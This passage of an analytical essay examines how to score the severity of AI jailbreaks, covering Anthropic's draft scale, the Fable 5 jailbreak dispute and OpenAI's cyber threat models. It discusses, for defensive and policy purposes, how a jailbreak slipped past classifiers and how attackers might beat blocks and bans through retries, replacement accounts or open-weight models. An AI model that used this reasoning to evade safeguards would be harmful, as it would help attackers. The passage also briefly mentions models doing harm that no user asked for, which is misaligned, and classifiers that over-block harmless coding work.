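Capability gain and ease can overlap. Turning a model's output into a working attack can take hacking skill too, so a grader could mark down the same weakness under both axes. For example, unreliable code lowers capability gain because an expert has to check it, and it could also lower ease because the attacker has to keep trying.

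### From four scores to one level

The grader scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, or "Informational", however easy or famous it is. Otherwise the grader adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level: Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4).

Anthropic published the table that converts totals to levels as an image, and Mitchell's coverage doesn't reproduce the cut-offs. Mitchell's examples from the two ends of the scale are a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) and a harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials (CJS-0).

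The levels are supposed to be exponential, with each one several times more serious than the last. Anthropic doesn't give the multiple. If it were three, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1, and if it were five, 125 times. Either way, a one-level disagreement is large, and two CJS-2 jailbreaks don't add up to a CJS-4.

A grader can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. The draft gives three examples of when to raise it:

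- The jailbreak produces something dangerous enough to demand a response by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. This applies even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no near-term way to stop it.
- It combines with other unfixed jailbreaks into something materially worse.

The one-way rule makes sense because developers are likely to use the scale to grade jailbreaks of their own products, and they have an obvious reason to understate the severity. The rule removes the easiest way to do that, although a developer could still give lower scores on the axes.

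### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic demonstrates the method with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j. Log4j is a small component that a vast number of programs use to keep records of what they do. An attacker could run their own code on a machine by sending text that the program would record.

In all three versions of the example, a jailbroken model finds the Log4Shell flaw. Two versions are set in December 2021, when the flaw became public, and assume that no other tool or AI model could find it. The third is set in the present.

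In December 2021, the capability gain would be large, because an attacker would get a way into a great many computers that no scanner could have given them. The other scores depend on the technique. If it could find only this one flaw, the rules would give it zero for breadth, and if it took months of secret specialist work, it would also get zero for discoverability. The total could then be modest even though the flaw was one of the worst in years. Scorers could use their discretion to raise the level, since the draft gives a new critical flaw in widely used software as an example of a reason to do so.

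Every scanner now detects Log4Shell. This change in the baseline alone reduces the capability gain to zero, so the scoring stops at CJS-0. The score would be the same even if the prompt were widely available online and worked the first time.

By contrast, Log4Shell got the maximum CVSS base score of 10 in 2021 and still has it, because an unpatched server is as easy to break into now as it was then. The two results are compatible because CVSS rates the flaw itself, while CJS rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's chances of finding it.

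A demonstration can be a poor guide to a jailbreak's severity. A responsible researcher reporting a jailbreak may well demonstrate it on an old, patched flaw such as Log4Shell. Judged by that demonstration alone, the capability gain is zero. But the jailbreak could be serious if the technique also makes the model search unfamiliar code for unknown flaws. The grader therefore has to find out what else the technique makes the model do, which may take much more work than confirming the report. The grader could also overrate the jailbreak, because a model may recognise Log4Shell from its training data without being able to find new flaws.

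### What happens when the scores are added

Adding the four scores lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on another. Suppose, purely for illustration, that capability gain runs from 0 to 4 and the other axes from 0 to 2:

| Hypothetical jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular prompt that gives slightly better help than public tools, on almost any task | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
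| A secret, difficult technique that produces expert-level browser exploits | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The popular prompt scores higher, although many security teams would worry more about the browser exploits. The draft lets a grader raise the secret technique's level if the sum understates the danger, but not lower the popular prompt's level if publicity and convenience have inflated it. If scores were often inflated this way, the upper levels would fill with well-known jailbreaks of little consequence, and people would start to ignore high ratings.

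However, there is a reasonable case for adding the scores. The harm from a jailbreak is roughly the damage each use does multiplied by how many people can use it and how often they succeed. On an exponential scale, adding scores multiplies the underlying quantities. If each point stood for a threefold increase in harm, the popular prompt's two extra points would make it nine times as harmful, because so many more people could use it.

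Adding the scores works only if a point on one axis represents about the same multiple as a point on another. Anthropic gives no evidence that it does, and there is no obvious reason to expect it. Publishing a secret technique could increase the number of people able to use it from five to 50,000, while an extra point for breadth might only double the number of targets. The sum could therefore give too little weight to publicity in some cases and too much in others.

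This reading of the sum also explains why capability gain needs its special rule, under which a zero makes the whole total zero. A zero in a sum doesn't cancel the other scores, so without the rule a famous, easy and useless jailbreak would still score points on three axes. But the rule also makes small differences near zero matter far more than differences higher up. In the illustration above, lowering the popular prompt's capability gain from 1 to 0 takes its total from 7 to 0, while lowering the secret technique's from 4 to 3 lowers its total by only one point. Deciding whether a small gain counts as any gain at all is therefore the most consequential judgement on the scale, and it may be the hardest.

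A cap would reduce the problem. The framework could, for example, require a written reason for rating a jailbreak above CJS-2 if it has the lowest non-zero capability gain. Graders would still have to decide what counts as a small gain, but a weak jailbreak could no longer reach the top of the scale just because it is well known and easy to use.

### Why a rating goes out of date

A single public announcement was enough to lower Log4Shell to CJS-0. More often, the baseline will move gradually as other models improve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that today's advanced capability may become commonplace defensive practice.

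A jailbreak's severity rating can change a lot in four or five months. In July, a jailbreak that unlocked all of Fable 5's hacking skills would have given attackers capabilities they couldn't get from a downloadable model. Since the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, the same jailbreak would add much less to what attackers can do, at least for the kinds of attack on which Kimi matches Mythos 5, Fable 5's less restricted twin. A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools and models that the grader compared.

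A jailbreak's discoverability score usually rises over time. It can be zero while a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, then reach the maximum the day someone posts it online. An old jailbreak can therefore become more or less severe, depending on whether the technique leaks before other models become as capable.

Rescoring capability gain properly is expensive because someone has to run the same tasks on the newest open-weight models and specialised tools, with enough attempts to tell a reliable ability from a lucky success. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) also called the choice of baseline for comparison an open question that shared industry practice might help resolve. The choice is complicated by other companies' badly protected models, such as Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI found cheap to jailbreak. If jailbroken Grok counts as an existing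 tool, one developer's weak safeguards lower the official severity of jailbreaks of every other developer's models.

### Would two graders agree?

Much of the draft relies on words that careful people could interpret differently. For example, graders could disagree about how much faster an expert must work before a jailbreak "significantly accelerates" them. Anthropic's post reports no trial in which several people scored the same jailbreaks independently, so nobody outside the project can tell how often graders would choose the same level. If two graders differed by one point on each axis, their totals could be four points apart.

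The instructions for scoring discoverability conflict in some cases. A technique gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, but zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A simple trick that a researcher reports privately fits both descriptions. The full score seems right, because the researcher's silence doesn't stop others from finding it.

Judging a model's output is difficult even before considering severity. *JADES* (2025), a paper on automated grading of jailbreaks, describes human experts as the gold standard for accuracy but far too expensive for large-scale use. Cheaper methods look for signs such as the word "sure" or toxic language, neither of which proves that the model gave any real help. Scoring with CJS requires more than spotting these signs, because the grader has to know whether an exploit works and whether an expert would have wanted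 it. For a serious report, a specialist would probably have to run the code in a laboratory.

Disagreements over severity are already common. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies dispute the severity of jailbreaks that researchers report, even when the researchers come from FAR.AI, the established testing organisation he leads. Shared axes would show where the two sides disagree, though they wouldn't settle who makes the final decision. If a company accepts a researcher's assessment of breadth and ease and disputes only the capability gain, both sides can test that remaining point.

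### What software security learned from CVSS

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with nearly two decades of experience with CVSS. CVSS gave software makers, security teams and regulators a common way to describe how severe a flaw was. Many organisations then began using the score to decide which flaws to fix first, although it was poorly suited to that.

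A CVSS base score describes how bad a flaw could be in theory. It doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether the affected computer is reachable from the internet or whether the business depends on it. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CVSS lets organisations adjust the score for their own circumstances, but most don't.

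Other systems now fill some of the gaps:

- **The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)** estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 features of the flaw and of recent attacks. According to Resilient Cyber, it can match the risk coverage of a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work.
- **Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)** replaces the single number with a series of questions that lead to a decision. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has adopted it in place of CVSS for setting federal agencies' repair deadlines.

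CJS avoids part of the CVSS problem because two of its four axes, ease of weaponization and discoverability, roughly indicate how likely attackers are to use a jailbreak. The CVSS base score has no close equivalent of discoverability. But none of the CJS axes records whether attackers are already using the jailbreak, so under the draft rules active use could affect the level only through the grader's discretion. This omission is odd because Anthropic's June outline illustrates the most severe class with a jailbreak that someone is actively using to devastate power grids or banking systems. For that class, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity.

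A version of EPSS for jailbreaks would be hard to build. EPSS can draw on attack data from many security companies, but evidence that someone is using a jailbreak is mostly in the private logs of the affected model's developer, if such logs exist.

Resilient Cyber also argues that a score should reflect where the model is running, because jailbreaking a customer service chatbot and jailbreaking a model that controls a company's live systems are completely different risks, even if the technique is identical. This is true, but it mostly applies when an attacker turns an organisation's own AI against it. CJS addresses a different threat, in which an attacker uses a public model as a hacking tool. This attacker works from their own computers and chooses their own targets, so the model's usual job hardly matters. A bank worried about the agents it has installed would need another score as well.

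*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that an assessment of misuse risk should combine technical capability with operational factors and impact. It also describes earlier cases in which researchers put substantial resources into studying capabilities that never became practical threats. One operational factor missing from CJS is the chance of getting caught. A jailbreak that needs 300 suspicious messages from one account is less useful than one that needs three, because the developer has far more opportunities to notice and ban the user. The draft's ease score would partly reflect this, since many retries lower it, but a long attack can also attract attention when every message works the first time.

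SSVC suggests using a decision tree instead of adding up scores. A grader could first establish whether the jailbreak gives experts anything new, then whether attackers already have it, and then whether the developer can block it quickly. Each combination of answers would lead to a set response. A high score for publicity could then never mask a small capability gain. The disadvantage is that people who disagree about the right response would have to argue about the whole tree, whereas with a score they can agree on the measurement and act on it differently.

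### Scores that measure something else

Several other public scores involve jailbreaks, and it would be easy to mistake them for competitors of CJS. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* is the closest. 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks and uses JEF to rank what they send in. The score runs from 0 to 10:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

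The first three terms are the shares of AI companies, models and forbidden subjects on which the technique works. If the technique can't be adapted to other subjects, the subject term is zero. Fidelity is the average quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a technique works on 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity, and scores 6.95.

JEF has no term for what an attacker could already do. Its listed tests cover producing illegal drugs, a nerve agent and anthrax, and reciting a passage from *Harry Potter*, but none covers hacking. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a later version that has seven scoring attributes and covers harms such as genetic manipulation.

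The formula can produce strange results if read as a measure of danger. With 0DIN's maximum counts of 5 companies and 31 models, a technique that only made every model recite *Harry Potter* perfectly would score 7.0 if fidelity counted only that subject. A technique that drew perfect answers on every forbidden subject, but only from the most capable model, would score about 6.5. This ranking isn't absurd for 0DIN's purposes, since a technique that works on every model reveals a weakness that many companies need to fix.

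The same fact can move JEF and CJS in opposite directions. A jailbreak that works on ten models instead of one gets a higher JEF score. But if the weaker models among those ten produce equally useful attacks, the strongest model adds little, and the capability gain from jailbreaking it may be lower under CJS.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures what it calls the Resilience Gap. It tests a model with ordinary harmful requests, then with jailbreak techniques, and grades both sets of answers by the same rubric. The gap is the difference between the two results. If a model responded safely to 95% of the ordinary requests and 75% of the jailbreak attempts, the gap would be 20 percentage points.

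This number rates a model, so it can't show which of two jailbreaks to fix first. It can also mislead when used alone to compare models. A model that responded safely to 50% of ordinary requests and 48% of disguised ones would have a gap of only 2 points, so it would look more resilient than the model above despite being far less safe. MLCommons (2026) released version 0.7 of the benchmark in February and plans to extend it to requests that combine text and images.

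Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another rating of models, the Safety Index, on December 1. It combines four public tests with the company's own test of whether a model's refusals survive common jailbreak techniques. It also gives credit for answering harmless requests, so a model can't get a good score by refusing everything. A customer choosing a model might find the index more useful than CJS, but it doesn't measure how much harm follows when a refusal fails.

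### The draft since July

As of late November 2026, Anthropic hadn't changed the text of its proposal and still described it as an early draft. No other developer or government appears to have adopted the scale.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. The system grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which seem very close to three of Anthropic's four axes. Anthropic belongs to the Forum, but it is unclear whether the new proposal builds on CJS or is meant to replace it.

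The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, has been developing a broader system called AIVSS, which covers jailbreaks as well as problems such as poisoned training data and misaligned agents. Resilient Cyber describes OWASP as the most natural organization to host a shared standard, though its author is a founding member of AIVSS and acknowledges the bias. The concern about separate scales is still sensible, because if each company and regulator has its own, a "high" rating from one will mean little to the others.

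## Was the Fable 5 jailbreak serious or marginal?

The results Amazon's researchers got by jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 were marginal, because much weaker models could do the same things. Nobody has publicly established whether the same technique could have made the model do something worse. Much of the dispute between Anthropic and the US government came from confusing what the jailbreak did with what it might have made possible.

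Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

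### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic says the technique got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and that they needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts.

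It makes sense to test a model on known and planted flaws because the researchers can check its answers. But finding these flaws gives an attacker nothing new, and it doesn't show that the model would find flaws nobody knows about.

Anthropic's first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), didn't mention the exploit code. Published on the night of the order, it described a small number of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Anthropic may not have seen all the evidence by then. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports the company's complaint that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

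Other accounts made the finding sound much worse. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, cites public reports that the bypass unlocked unrestricted abilities such as finding zero-days and writing working exploits. The descriptions from Anthropic and Moussouris include one case of exploit code but don't support the claim about zero-days. If officials acted on the more serious version, they were responding to something the Amazon report didn't show, as far as outsiders can tell.

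### The government's case

Lutnick's letter is poor evidence of severity because he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited laws allowing controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he didn't identify any such use of Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

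David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed the next day that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). He said the government imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

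Both sides agree that Anthropic kept the model online until the order arrived, but they disagree about how reasonable that was. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. That would have been enough time to switch the models off but hardly enough to train and test a new classifier. According to ITPro, Amazon reportedly shared its findings with Anthropic first. If so, the company had known about the technique for longer than 90 minutes.

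None of this shows how serious the jailbreak was, because a company can be slow or stubborn whether a problem is serious or trivial.

The government's better argument was about the capabilities that the safeguards were meant to block. Fable 5 has the same underlying hacking skills as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted because of those skills. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, the flaws in the Amazon report mattered less than someone having bypassed the safeguards within days of the launch.

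In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. He didn't say what the evaluation had found. Four members of Congress had asked Lutnick for the evaluation in June, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability.

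The order may have had another motive. Semafor reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion did influence the order, the order is even weaker evidence about how serious Amazon's finding was.

### Anthropic's replication

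Anthropic's main evidence is its finding that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic names eight models that it tested, and all eight could produce the same exploit code demonstration. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much smaller than Fable 5. According to Anthropic's June 12 statement, other public models could also find the flaws without any bypass.

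Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and it hasn't said how many attempts each model needed. That omission matters less here than it would for a difficult attack, because the flaws were simple and either already public or planted. Amazon and the government also had the report and could repeat the comparison, so a false claim would have been risky.

CAISI's view is harder to use as evidence. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is striking because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, but we have only Anthropic's account of it. The judgement also covers the safeguards as a whole, which could be very strong and still have one serious hole. Anthropic doesn't report what CAISI thought of this particular jailbreak.

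Moussouris thought the order was misguided. She argued that the report showed ordinary defensive work, and that Anthropic couldn't remove the capability without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic had asked for her opinion, but she also sits on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department and has long experience of how companies handle vulnerability reports.

Dozens of other security professionals, and later more than 100, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon report, so the letter is evidence about the general capabilities of AI models, not about this jailbreak.

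The letter also claimed more than it needed to. Anthropic itself maintains that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. If so, a jailbreak that unlocked all of its abilities in June would have mattered a lot. But Amazon's finding could be marginal even if Mythos 5 is exceptional, as long as the technique didn't unlock the abilities that set the model apart.

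### What the replication leaves open

A test that every model passes doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. Anthropic's comparison therefore shows that the results in the Amazon report added nothing to what attackers already had, but not how Fable 5 would have done on harder targets with the same technique.

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi gives a good analogy for the government's view, which he rejects. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the escape is the worrying part. He thinks there was no such escape here because Fable 5 was doing routine defensive work that its makers should want it to do.

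Anthropic similarly says the technique reached only a borderline behaviour within the safety margin. A request for a complete chain of exploits would look far more dangerous, so a technique that works on borderline requests might well fail on that one. This is plausible, especially as the classifiers check the model's output as well as the user's request.

The exploit code is harder to explain this way. Anthropic intends to block exploit writing in Fable 5, so the technique appears to have gotten at least one answer from beyond the safety margin. The answer was worthless to an attacker because Haiku 4.5 could produce it too, but that doesn't explain why the classifier didn't block it.

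Thezvi proposes an experiment that could settle most of this. It would use real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't. People who don't know where the flaw is would try to exploit the software, some using Fable 5 with the bypass technique and others using the weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did no better, the bypass wasn't releasing the abilities the government was worried about.

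The test wouldn't have to be large. With 20 such flaws and no successes, a true success rate above about 14% would be unlikely. The testers would have to handle dangerous flaws carefully, but Anthropic and the government already had the model, the technique and people who could do the work. Neither Anthropic's account of its review nor the officials who defended the order mentioned such a test.

Some separate evidence suggests that experts could get further into Fable 5. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's safety documentation for the model. Anthropic reported there that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. CNAS doesn't say what that jailbreak made available, and Anthropic maintained on June 12 that no tester had found a universal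 one. We can infer little about Amazon's technique from this, but it makes the general worry about the barrier seem more plausible.

### Scoring the finding

Anthropic wrote its draft severity scale after Lutnick issued the order. Applying it shows where careful graders could disagree about the same public facts.

| Axis | Reason for a low score | Reason for a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | All eight models named by Anthropic reproduced the exploit demonstration | No published test on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find |
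| Breadth | Mostly one kind of task, on code the researchers chose | Worked on several flaws, in existing and new code |
| Ease of weaponization | Several manual steps | Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple |
| Discoverability | Amazon reported it privately | Public accounts described it by June 15 |

Breadth is the least controversial criterion. The technique worked on more than one vulnerability, so it doesn't get the zero that the draft gives to single-flaw techniques. But nobody has reported that it helped with other stages of an attack, such as moving through a network, so a high score would be hard to justify.

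The ease axis is meant to measure how much skill with language models a technique requires. If the manual steps mainly took programming skill, a grader should mostly ignore them on this axis and score the technique as easy. It is unclear from Moussouris's description which kind of skill the steps took.

Amazon had reported the technique privately, but it became easier to discover within days because people arguing that the jailbreak was harmless described it in print. Publishing it was reasonable if they were right, but would have been a bad mistake otherwise.

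A zero for capability gain makes the jailbreak CJS-0, whatever its other scores. A grader might instead score capability gain at 1, because the technique might enable more than the demonstration showed. On the illustrative ranges from the previous section, adding 1 for breadth and 2 for each of the last two axes would bring the total to 6 out of 10.

Zero seems the better provisional score, because the only outputs anyone has described gave attackers nothing new. The score should come with a note that nobody had published a test on difficult targets, and a grader should be ready to change it quickly. Anthropic wrote the scale during and after this dispute, so a result in its favour isn't surprising, but an independent scale proposed by CNAS would give much the same answer on at least one of its four axes. That axis measures how dangerous the released content is, and CNAS places "already-available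 capabilities" at the low end.

Moussouris said that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", which she meant as a reason to leave the model alone. But the draft lists the lack of a near-term fix as a reason to raise a jailbreak's severity, so her claim would support a higher rating.

### What the response cost

The order cut off all users of Fable 5 to keep some people from using it. Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and they lost access for more than two weeks. This broad effect was intentional. Thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei told him the order meant the model couldn't remain available.

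Defenders also lost Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. The jailbreak is a weak justification for this part of the order, because it got around Fable 5's safeguards and the Mythos 5 partners were already allowed to work with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that even after the partial return on June 26, organisations the administration had not approved still needed a licence. Axios also reported that the loss had set back the cyber capabilities of US allies.

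*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that when the government lifted the controls, Lutnick cited an updated evaluation of the risk and Anthropic's commitments to cooperate on security. He kept the right to bring the licence requirement back, and the government didn't concede that the finding was marginal.

Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in the Amazon report. It blocks the report's technique in over 99% of cases, though that figure doesn't cover variations on the technique. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

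The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users had already found the first release too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic hasn't published the size of the increase, but even a small one could affect many people. If Fable 5 received 10 million harmless coding requests in a day, blocking one more in every thousand would stop another 10,000. In July, Moussouris complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" were holding back defenders and wasting computing power.

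Requests that the classifier blocks still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's own tests. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop them, the classifier does almost nothing to prevent an attacker from getting the results in the Amazon report. Its value depends on whether the technique could have gotten more out of Fable 5 than Amazon's researchers showed.

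## What would have to happen for a jailbreak to lead to a national-scale attack?

For a jailbreak to lead to a national-scale attack, the model would have to help attackers overcome the obstacles that had stopped them, and keep helping until they finished. AI companies study this through threat modelling, in which they imagine a disaster and work backwards to the points where a model's help would make the difference. The Frontier Model Forum recommends starting with the worst outcomes, using precedents such as NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017. A developer then describes the attacker and the stages of the attack, identifies where attackers usually get stuck, and concentrates its safeguards there.

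### Three catastrophic scenarios

In July 2026, OpenAI named three kinds of cyberattack that it would treat as catastrophic:

- an intrusion into industrial control systems, the computers that run physical processes such as power generation and water treatment
- a "wormable" flaw in widely used software, which would let malicious code spread from one computer to the next by itself
- an intrusion into international banking systems that costs billions of dollars

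OpenAI keeps further details in an internal report, partly because they could help attackers. Even without those details, the model's role would clearly differ from one attack to another. Once an attacker has a working exploit for a wormable flaw, the malicious code can spread without more help from the model, so the AI company can only intervene while the attacker is still developing the exploit. Attacks on a power company or a bank take place inside the victim's network, so its staff also have a chance to stop them.

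In September, OpenAI kept all three scenarios for GPT-6 Astra and widened the industrial one to include other critical infrastructure. OpenAI assesses the risk from a whole operation or campaign because an attacker could combine permitted steps from several sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. It also considers attackers taking over a trusted defender's account and the model doing harm that no user asked for, neither of which requires a jailbreak.

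### What holds attackers back

In its July threat model, OpenAI judged that mid-tier nation states, cyberterrorist groups and criminal organisations lacked the technical skills, resources, bandwidth (probably meaning people's time), hardware and budget to carry out these attacks while evading defences. It described its models' recent gains as "broad but shallow". The models could search for vulnerabilities for long periods, possibly at scale against poorly protected targets, but this wouldn't necessarily remove the obstacles to attacking well-protected ones.

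OpenAI's examples don't include the most capable states, presumably because those states already have the skills and money. A jailbreak would add less to what they can do, though it could still save them time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies' risk thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers and rarely discuss the best-resourced groups, even though they may be able to do the most harm.

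Some of the obstacles on OpenAI's list look smaller now than they did in July. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy at low cost, so the price of using a model seems unlikely to stop even a small group. Skill is also becoming less of a barrier. OpenAI reports that the average success rate in Irregular's tests of long attacks rose from about 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

Scores for evading defences show no sign of the improvement seen in the longer tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's short evasion challenges, no better than GPT-5.5 (54%) or GPT-5.6 Sol (56%), though these scores are imprecise because Irregular's whole set has only 22 challenges. A model also can't supply industrial equipment to practise on, or a way to keep billions of dollars after stealing them. An attacker who jailbroke today's best model would probably still have to solve these problems.

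### The arithmetic of a long attack

OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because a serious attack takes many conversation turns. But repeated blocks add much work only if each one sets the attacker back.

Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and each request has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. If a single block ends the attempt, about 0.5% of attempts get through all 50 steps. If the attacker can retry blocked requests without limit, completing all 50 steps takes about 56 requests on average.

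Account bans fall between these two extremes. Suppose that a blocked request sometimes gets the attacker banned, which ends the attack, and that otherwise they can try again. If *p* is the chance that a request gets through and *b* is the chance that a block leads to a ban, the chance of completing one step is:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Raising this to the 50th power gives the chance of completing the whole attack.

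| Chance that a request gets through | No bans | 10% of blocks lead to a ban | 50% of blocks lead to a ban | Every block leads to a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.9% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 100% | 58% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 100% | 95% | 78% | 61% |

In the 90% row, whether the attacker finishes depends almost entirely on whether blocks lead to bans. The 99% row shows why OpenAI is right to worry about universal jailbreaks. A technique that nearly always works rarely triggers a block, so the attacker will probably finish even if every block leads to a ban. To stop them, the developer has to recognise the attack from requests that its classifiers allowed.

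OpenAI monitors accounts across conversations and can flag one for repeated attempts to chain exploits together or for a pattern of escalation. It also makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. An attacker flagged early would then find the remaining steps harder.

The table is based on the assumption that a ban ends the attack, but the attacker may be able to open another account and carry on from the same point. In that case, even if half of all blocks led to bans, the attacker in the 90% row would lose only about three accounts over the whole attack. That loss would hardly have slowed the hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys. Bans therefore work much better when the developer also makes accounts hard to replace or steal.

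The same arithmetic applies to improvements in refusal training. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those rates applied to every step of a 50-step attack with free retries, the attacker would need about 590 requests instead of 120. An automated attacker could easily send five times as many requests, but the number of refusals would rise from about 70 to almost 540, and each one gives OpenAI another chance to notice the attack.

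### Failures that retries can't fix

The example also assumes that every failure is random, but some requests may fail every time. Retrying won't help with those, so the attacker has to find another technique or route.

The same applies when a step is beyond the model's ability. GPT-6 Astra's 59% in Irregular's long tests was an average over repeated attempts. The model solved nine of the ten challenges at least once, so retrying helped a lot on most of them, but it never solved the tenth. In July, OpenAI reported a similar result from AISI's "Doing Life" range, a 23-step attack on a simulated network with antivirus software on every computer. GPT-5.6 Sol reached step 21 in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished. An attacker with a perfect jailbreak would have faced the same obstacle, unless they could do the last steps themselves.

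### When a narrow jailbreak is enough

OpenAI's argument is weaker if most of the steps don't need a jailbreak. Much of an attack looks like ordinary computer work, such as reading error messages or fixing a script. Suppose only five of the 50 steps would trigger the safeguards, and each of those has a 90% chance of getting through. About 59% of attempts would then finish, even if a single block ended the attack.

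An attacker could also do most of the work on an open-weight model and use the jailbroken one only for steps where the weaker model fails. If it fails at only one step, such as writing a difficult exploit, a narrow jailbreak could be enough. This is most worrying for the wormable flaw, where one exploit may be all the attacker lacks.

OpenAI seems to have allowed for this in September. It still prioritizes widely reusable jailbreaks but also covers narrower failures that enable "a consequential step in a severe-harm pathway". That is a better rule than ranking jailbreaks by breadth alone.

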